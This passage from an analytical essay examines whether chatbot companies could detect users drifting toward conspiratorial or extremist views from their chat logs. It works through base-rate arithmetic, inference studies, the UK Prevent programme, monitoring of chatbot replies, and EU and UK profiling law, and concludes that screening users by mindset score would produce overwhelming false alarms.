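How well a detector would work depends on three numbers. The base rate is the share of users who have the property the company is looking for. Sensitivity is the share of those people whom the detector flags, and specificity is the share of everyone else whom it does not flag. Together they determine the positive predictive value, the share of flagged people who have the property.

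Suppose a company has 1,000,000 users and 1 in 10,000 of them, or 100 people, is moving towards extremist violence. Suppose the detector's sensitivity and specificity are both 87%, the median accuracy of Corso and colleagues' classifiers. The detector would flag 87 of the 100 and miss 13. It would also flag 13% of the other 999,900 users, which is 129,987 people. Of the 130,074 flags, 87 would be correct, or about 1 in 1,495.

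The error rate on chatbot users would probably be higher, because the 87% accuracy comes from classifiers trained separately for each forum, and a chatbot has no forums. The single classifier that ignored forums was 76% accurate. With error rates of 24%, about 1 flag in 3,159 would be correct.

| Base rate | True cases per million users | Caught (13% error) | False alarms (13% error) | Flags that are correct (13% error) | Flags that are correct (24% error) |
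|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 87 | 129,987 | 1 in 1,495 | 1 in 3,159 |
| 1 in 100 | 10,000 | 8,700 | 128,700 | 6.3% | 3.1% |
| 19 in 100 | 190,000 | 165,300 | 105,300 | 61% | 43% |

The last row uses the share of Americans who agreed with all four generic conspiratorial ideas in the 50-state survey. If the company only wanted to find people with a conspiratorial mindset, more than half of its flags could be correct. But it would flag 270,600 people per million, and hardly any of them would be a danger to anyone.

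These calculations are generous to the detector, because Corso and colleagues' classifiers recognise people who have commented in r/conspiracy, not people moving towards violence.

When a detector with 13% error flags someone, the odds that they are a true case are multiplied by 87/13, or about 6.7. If 1 in 10,000 people is a true case, a flag would have to multiply the odds by about 10,000 for half of the flags to be right. In a group of a million people, a detector that still caught 87 of the 100 true cases could raise no more than 87 false alarms among the other 999,900, which means a specificity of about 99.99%.

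If the company flagged only the highest scores, a larger share of its flags would be correct, but it would miss nearly all of the people it was looking for. If both groups' scores follow bell curves of the same width, a threshold with 99.99% specificity would catch about 7 of the 100 true cases and produce 100 false alarms. A threshold strict enough for half the flags to be correct would catch about 1 true case in 300. The exact numbers depend on the shape of the curves.

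Reviewing every flag by hand isn't a good solution either. At five minutes each, the 130,074 flags per million users would take about 10,800 hours to review, or a year of full-time work for six people. The reviewers would also need another way to recognise the 87 true cases, and if they had one, the company could use that instead.

Checking users repeatedly increases the number who are wrongly flagged. If the detector's mistakes were independent from month to month, monthly checks would wrongly flag 81% of harmless users at least once in a year. In practice, it would probably make many of the same mistakes each month, so it would wrongly flag fewer people but flag them repeatedly.

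In *Machine Learning Against Terrorism*, Verhelst, Stannat and Mecacci (2020) reached a similar conclusion about mass surveillance by governments. They argued that applying machine learning to data collected in bulk is unlikely to identify terrorists in time to prevent attacks, partly because terrorism takes such diverse forms.

### Would the signal carry over from Reddit?

No one seems to have published a test of whether a conspiratorial mindset shows in chatbot logs. A detector trained on Reddit would probably be less accurate on chatbot logs, because people use chatbots for different purposes and write to them differently.

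*Mind the Gap* (2025) compared messages to AI assistants with messages to human agents. The messages to humans scored 14.5% higher for politeness and formality and 5.3% higher for grammar, while those to AI were shorter and more direct. This is a problem for the Reddit classifiers, which relied heavily on swearing, filler and comment length, because all three vary with how formally people write. Ordinary chatbot users might look like r/conspiracy commenters because they write bluntly, or they might drop filler such as "I mean" and "you know" when instructing a chatbot, which would hide one of the main signs. Emotional expression was similar in the two settings, so angry words may transfer better to chatbot messages, but anger was a strong clue in fewer forums.

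Much of what people type into a chatbot also doesn't express their own views. A novelist might ask for a cult leader's speech, a student might ask for an outline of theories about the moon landings, and a father might paste in his son's messages and ask whether to worry. A program that counts words would treat all of this as the user's own language. Debunkers are a particular problem because checking a suspicious claim is an ordinary reason to use a chatbot.

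Chat logs also lack some of the best clues available on Reddit. Contact with existing members was the best predictor of who would join a conspiracy community, and Bertani and colleagues examined whether future incels took part in the same discussion threads as existing ones. A company can't see this kind of contact when a user talks only to its chatbot.

What users write depends partly on the chatbot's replies. In *Large Language Models Can Infer Personality from Free-Form User Interactions* (2024), a chatbot's estimates of personality were most accurate when the researchers told it to draw out relevant information, with an average correlation of 0.44. Similarly, a chatbot that asks follow-up questions about a user's suspicions will collect more suspicious text than one that gives a short answer. A chatbot with memory may also bring the subject up again weeks later. A new version of the chatbot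 could therefore raise people's scores even if their beliefs hadn't changed.

Finally, accounts don't always match individual people. Colleagues may share an account at work, and someone who opens a second account starts again with no history. A teenager may also use a parent's account, and if he starts asking about secret societies, the parent could appear to be drifting quickly toward a conspiratorial mindset.

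The privacy of chatbot conversations might help a detector, since people may tell a chatbot things they would never post on Reddit, but it is unclear how much they reveal about their politics.

### What can researchers infer from chat logs?

Zaman and Garimella (2026) collected the complete ChatGPT histories of 1,057 people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan for *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*. Before any filtering, 34.5% of messages contained personal information, but only 1.5% of those revealed political views, or about 1 in 190 of all messages.

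The researchers removed messages in which people explicitly described themselves, then asked a language model to guess each person's characteristics from the remaining messages. They scored the guesses with F1, which combines the share of the model's positive answers that are right with the share of true cases it finds (1 is perfect).

| Characteristic | F1 |
|---|---|
| Country | 0.86 |
| Gender | 0.76 |
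| Age bracket | 0.51 |
| Voting preference (212 people in India) | 0.52 |

Voting preference is the closest of these to a conspiratorial mindset, and the model was not good at guessing it. ChatGPT logs still revealed more about voting preference than the same people's Google searches (0.46) or the YouTube videos they watched (0.29).

The mistakes followed stereotypes. The model tended to treat technical questions as a sign that someone was a man, and it classified 165 of the 360 women as men. It often treated fluent English as a sign that someone was American, and it did not correctly identify anyone aged 45 or over. A mindset detector could easily make similar mistakes, such as treating a software engineer's or a refugee's questions about surveillance as a sign of paranoia.

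Personality is also hard to infer. Cögendez, Zimmermann and Zufferey trained models on 62,090 chats from 668 ChatGPT users (*Can LLMs Infer Conversational Agent Users' Personality Traits from Chat History?*, 2026). The models sorted people into three levels of each Big Five trait and did better than chance in several cases. *AI can predict your personality from chat history, study finds* (Desmarais, 2026) reports that accuracy reached 61% at best and was higher with longer histories. The best results for extraversion came from chats about relationships and personal reflection, where accuracy was 44% above the baseline, or about 48% if the baseline was one in three.

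This suggests that people who confide in a chatbot are much easier to profile than people who use it for tasks like fixing spreadsheets. But even personal conversations may reveal little about how suspicious someone is. In *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real World Conversations?* (2025), the best model's estimates of whether interviewees tended to find fault with others correlated at only 0.17 with the interviewees' own answers about themselves.

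Studies like these could test a mindset detector without much extra work. People who donate their chat histories already fill in questionnaires, so researchers could add the five statements of the Conspiracy Mentality Questionnaire and see whether anything in the logs predicts the answers.

### Early score, change score or stated plan?

A company could look for three different kinds of signal, and they would find different people.

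| Signal | What it could catch | What it would miss | What it could get wrong about the cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed score from a user's first weeks | People who arrive with suspicious beliefs and write accordingly | People who change later, and guarded people | Earlier exposure elsewhere can look like a lasting trait |
| A change in one person's score | Drift while using the chatbot | People whose beliefs were already extreme and stay the same | A life event or greater openness can look like influence |
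| A stated plan or threat | People who reveal an intention to cause harm | People who plan without telling the chatbot | Very little, because the danger doesn't depend on where the intention came from |

An early score is the closest to what Corso and colleagues measured. The company could use it to act before anything alarming happened, but its main weakness is that a reviewer would then have nothing alarming to check. It can't show whether the chatbot changes people, because the score stays the same whatever happens next.

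Noise is likely to be a serious problem for change scores, even though they seem better suited to noticing drift. Surveys suggest that most people's conspiracy beliefs are very stable, and when people are stable, subtracting one noisy score from another leaves mostly noise. For example, if 90% of the variation in scores reflected real differences between people, and scores three months apart correlated at 0.85, only a third of the variation in change scores would reflect real change.

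Real changes in what someone writes can also have innocent causes. For example, a user might have started writing a thriller, and comparing them with similar users over the same weeks wouldn't reveal that.

Detecting stated plans catches fewer people than detecting a mindset, but the flags are much more likely to be right. Suppose only 30 of the 100 true cases reveal a plan to the chatbot, and 1 in 20,000 other users writes something that looks like one. A million users would then produce 30 correct flags and about 50 false alarms, so 3 flags in 8 would be right. In this made-up example, the detector misses most true cases but is still far more useful than one that finds 87 of them among 130,000 flags.

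Some attackers reveal their plans. Before a school stabbing in Finland in May 2025, a 16-year-old spent months refining a manifesto and an operational plan with a chatbot, according to the security association ASIS International. A user who never mentions a plan could still attack someone, but a mindset score would be very unreliable for finding that person.

A company could also combine the signals, for example by using changes in a user's language to help interpret an ambiguous threat. But it would have to show that adding the mindset score improves reviewers' decisions, because a high score might just lead them to mistake a bad joke for a real plan.

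### How well do people do at this?

The United Kingdom already runs a large programme that tries to identify people before they turn to terrorism. Under Prevent, schools, hospitals, councils and other public bodies refer people they worry about to the police, and relatives can too. According to the Home Office's *Prevent Programme Factsheet* (2026), specialist officers assess the referral and may pass it to a local panel called Channel, which includes people from services such as education and mental health. The panel can offer support such as mentoring or theological guidance, but the person has to agree. A referral doesn't create a criminal record.

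Rennolds (2026), in *Extreme right-wing ideology drives surge in referrals to UK anti-terror scheme*, reports a record number of referrals in England and Wales in the year to September 2025. The figures for later stages come from ASIS International, with the percentages worked out from them:

| Stage | Number | Share of referrals |
|---|---|---|
| Referrals | 10,293 | 100% |
| Cases discussed by a Channel panel | 2,159 | 21% |
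| Cases adopted for support | 1,810 | 18% |
| People who agreed to receive support | About 1,010 | 10% |

More than one referral in six led to an adopted case, compared with 1 correct flag in 1,495 in the example above. The two figures don't measure the same thing, since a panel can adopt a case without knowing whether the person would ever have become violent. But the difference is so large that referrals probably do have a real advantage. Teachers and doctors refer people they have met, and for a specific reason, so those people are far more likely than average to need attention.

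Even so, over four fifths of referrals don't lead to an adopted case. Not all of these are mistakes, since the police can direct people to other services. In the year to March 2025, 2,636 of 8,778 referrals (30%) needed no further action at all, up from 19% the year before, according to *Counter-terrorism*, a minister's written answer to Parliament (Jarvis, 2026). The Children's Commissioner for England counted 4,715 referrals of children in 2024–25, 79% of which were closed without going further.

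The share of adopted cases can also change quickly. As security minister, Jarvis (2025) reported that panels adopted 17% of referrals in the year to March 2025, up from 7% a year earlier. The people referred are unlikely to have become more than twice as dangerous in a year, so some of the increase probably came from changes in how officials and panels made decisions. The National Audit Office's *Reducing Radicalisation* (2026) warns that panels are discussing more borderline cases, which increases the risk that areas will treat similar people differently. It recommends agreeing on a common threshold.

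If experts who have met a person can't consistently agree on whether that person needs support, their decisions are a poor basis for training a detector. A detector could also be designed to find the wrong thing, since LBC reports that 56% of the people referred in the year to September 2025 had no identified ideology.

Scale would be another difficulty. If a detector with the 13% error rate screened 10 million chatbot users in England and Wales, it would flag 1.3 million of them, about 126 times the number of people referred to Prevent in a year. The Home Office says the rise in cases has already put pressure on the system, and it is testing new ways of spotting people at risk of radicalisation online.

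Identifying someone is not enough to stop them, either. *Lessons for Prevent*, a 2025 review by the lawyer David Anderson, examined two killers whose schools had referred them to Prevent years earlier. Ali Harbi Ali, who murdered the MP David Amess, began a mentoring programme that soon lapsed. Axel Rudakubana, who murdered three girls in Southport, never received Channel support. As at Tumbler Ridge, a more sensitive detector would not have fixed the main problem, because people had already noticed both of them.

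It is also hard to tell how much the support helps. The National Audit Office found evidence of a positive effect on people who receive it, but says it is inherently difficult to prove that Prevent reduces terrorism. Prevent Watch (2026), a group that campaigns against the programme, emphasises the audit's finding that the Home Office has done little to evaluate whether Channel works. Both findings can be true, since the people who accept support may already be the most willing to change.

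### Which response fits which cause?

A detector's value depends on whether people bring extremist beliefs to a chatbot or develop them while using it. Suppose 100 users in a million hold such beliefs after a year. If 90 of them already did when they signed up, even perfect answers from the chatbot could prevent at most 10 cases. Offering support to the other 90 would matter more than changing the chatbot's answers, although bad answers could still make some of those users worse.

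If only 10 held these beliefs at the start and the chatbot influenced the other 90, fixing the chatbot could prevent up to 90 cases. An early score would be almost useless for identifying those 90, because their beliefs wouldn't have changed yet. The company would also have no reason to limit the fix to people who look vulnerable, because the faulty answers could harm anyone.

The evidence favours a mix of people arriving already inclined towards extremism and the chatbot changing them. In that case, the obvious place to start is improving how the chatbot behaves with everyone. This helps if the chatbot is changing people, does little harm if it isn't, and doesn't require the company to know who is at risk. A detector is worth considering only if many people arrive already inclined towards extremism, early support helps them, and the company can't reach them in a less intrusive way.

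The company would also have to follow up users who leave, because a chatbot that questions people's suspicions may just drive some of them to a more agreeable chatbot.

### Research on groups of users

Researchers can tolerate many more mistakes about individuals if they only want to know how common the mindset is. Suppose 1% of users have a conspiratorial mindset, and the detector misclassifies 13% of users who have it and 13% of those who don't. It will flag 13.74% of all users. If the true share doubles to 2%, it will flag 14.48%. Researchers who know the error rates can calculate the true shares from these figures without knowing which individuals the detector got wrong.

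But the researchers need to know the error rates very precisely. If specificity fell from 87% to 86% and nobody noticed, they would estimate that 2.3% of users had the mindset when the true share was still 1%. A news event or a new version of the chatbot could easily cause an error of this size. To check the error rates, they would have to keep giving questionnaires to a random sample of consenting users.

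Research still creates privacy risks, because the same scores could identify individuals. A company could reduce these risks by working with volunteers, publishing only totals and deleting individual scores. Zaman and Garimella's results show that removing names isn't enough.

### Better replies

A company can also monitor the chatbot instead of its users. *Measuring Risk, Not Harm* (Akpinar, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a method developed at Microsoft for detecting eight kinds of risky behaviour in a chatbot's replies, such as claiming to have emotions, presenting itself as better than human relationships, or promising to agree with the user whatever the evidence. A simple classifier picks out suspicious replies, and a large language model then checks them. In a test on WildChat, the collection of public chats, this required 97.1% fewer checks than having the language model read everything.

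The researchers report an average precision of 86% (the share of flagged replies that actually showed the behaviour) and a sensitivity of 76% (the share of replies showing the behaviour that were flagged). But the test set deliberately contained an unusually large share of risky replies, and precision falls as the behaviour gets rarer. For example, if 30% of the test replies showed a behaviour and only 1% of ordinary replies did, the same detector's precision would drop from 86% to about 13%.

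False alarms matter much less here because they misjudge a chatbot's sentence rather than a person. Akpinar and colleagues warn against treating a single detection as evidence that someone has come to harm. They suggest adding up detections over time, and they found that risky replies tended to cluster within conversations.

Promoting a conspiracy theory is not one of the eight behaviours, but a company could add it. For example, the company could measure how often the chatbot treats a coincidence as proof of a plot, then train the next version to offer other explanations. This would help users with a conspiratorial mindset without the company having to identify them.

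The company could instead give different answers to people with high mindset scores. Even if those answers were better, it would be secretly profiling users and adjusting what it told them about the world, and users who suspected this would be right. The experiments in which chatbots reduced conspiracy beliefs didn't need a hidden score, because people described the theory themselves and the chatbot responded to it.

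### Offers of help

According to Reuters' *Crisis contractor for OpenAI, Anthropic eyes a move to combat extremism* (2026), the startup ThroughLine is developing a tool to refer ChatGPT users who show violent extremist tendencies to people and a chatbot for support. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google already use ThroughLine to direct users to crisis services.

The tool's definition of a "tendency" will matter a great deal, because defining it by a mindset score would produce about 130,000 mistaken offers per million users.

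GNET, a research network on extremism and technology, argues that online interventions can find people and start a conversation, but usually can't maintain the relationship needed to change someone's mind. People tend to lose interest if nobody follows up, and the organisations that could do this often have limited resources. Paying for more trained staff may therefore achieve more than building a better detector. There is also reason to expect modest results, since 44% of the people whose cases Prevent panels adopted did not agree to support.

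### Police referrals and the law on profiling

Reporting someone to the police because of a mindset score would be indefensible at error rates like these. In the example, officers would have to investigate 129,987 people who had done nothing, along with the 87 whom the company had correctly flagged. A stated threat or plan gives the police something to check, as the cases from Florida show.

EU law also treats the two differently. The AI Act bans AI systems that predict whether someone will commit a crime based solely on profiling or personality traits. It permits systems that support a human assessment already based on objective, verifiable facts linked to criminal activity. A mindset score closely resembles the banned kind, while a tool that helps reviewers assess a threat is closer to the permitted kind. It is less clear whether the ban applies to a company that screens users on its own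 initiative rather than for the police.

Data protection law applies even if the police are never involved. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), using personal data to evaluate someone's personality or behaviour is profiling. Information that reveals political opinions or religious or philosophical beliefs has extra protection, and a company generally needs explicit consent or another narrow exception to use it. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that this extra protection covers data that reveal sensitive facts indirectly, in a case where the name of someone's partner could reveal their sexual orientation. A score that indicates a user's political beliefs could well fall under the same rule. Zaman and Garimella's claim, which draws on earlier legal scholarship, that the GDPR offers "virtually no protection" against inferred data therefore seems too strong.

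The GDPR also restricts decisions with legal or similarly serious effects when computers make them without meaningful human involvement. A company can't necessarily avoid this restriction by having an employee approve each flag. In 2023 the same court held that calculating a credit score can itself count as such a decision if a lender relies heavily on the score.

The United States has no equivalent federal law covering all companies. California's privacy law treats inferences about a person's psychology, attitudes and behaviour as personal information when a company uses them to build a profile, which gives people some right to see those inferences.

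A detector could break discrimination law without using race, religion or sex as an input. Under Britain's Equality Act 2010, a practice that applies to everyone can be unlawful if it particularly disadvantages people of one race, religion or sex and the company can't justify it. British law may not protect conspiracy beliefs. In 2011 an employment tribunal rejected a claim by a police analyst who believed that the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the 2005 London bombings were inside jobs. But if a detector flagged Muslims more often because they ask about religion and foreign wars, they could have a claim whether or not they believed in any conspiracy.

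Prevent's ethnicity figures show how hard it can be to check for discrimination. LBC reports that, among referrals where ethnicity was recorded, 18% of people were Asian and 8% were black, about twice their shares of the population of England and Wales in the 2021 census. But ethnicity was recorded in only 52% of referrals, and people referred to Prevent are much younger than the general population, so the comparison can't show whether referrers treated anyone unfairly. A chatbot company usually knows even less about its users' ethnicity and religion. To find out whether its detector discriminated, it would have to ask a sample of users for this information or infer it, which would mean profiling them a second time.
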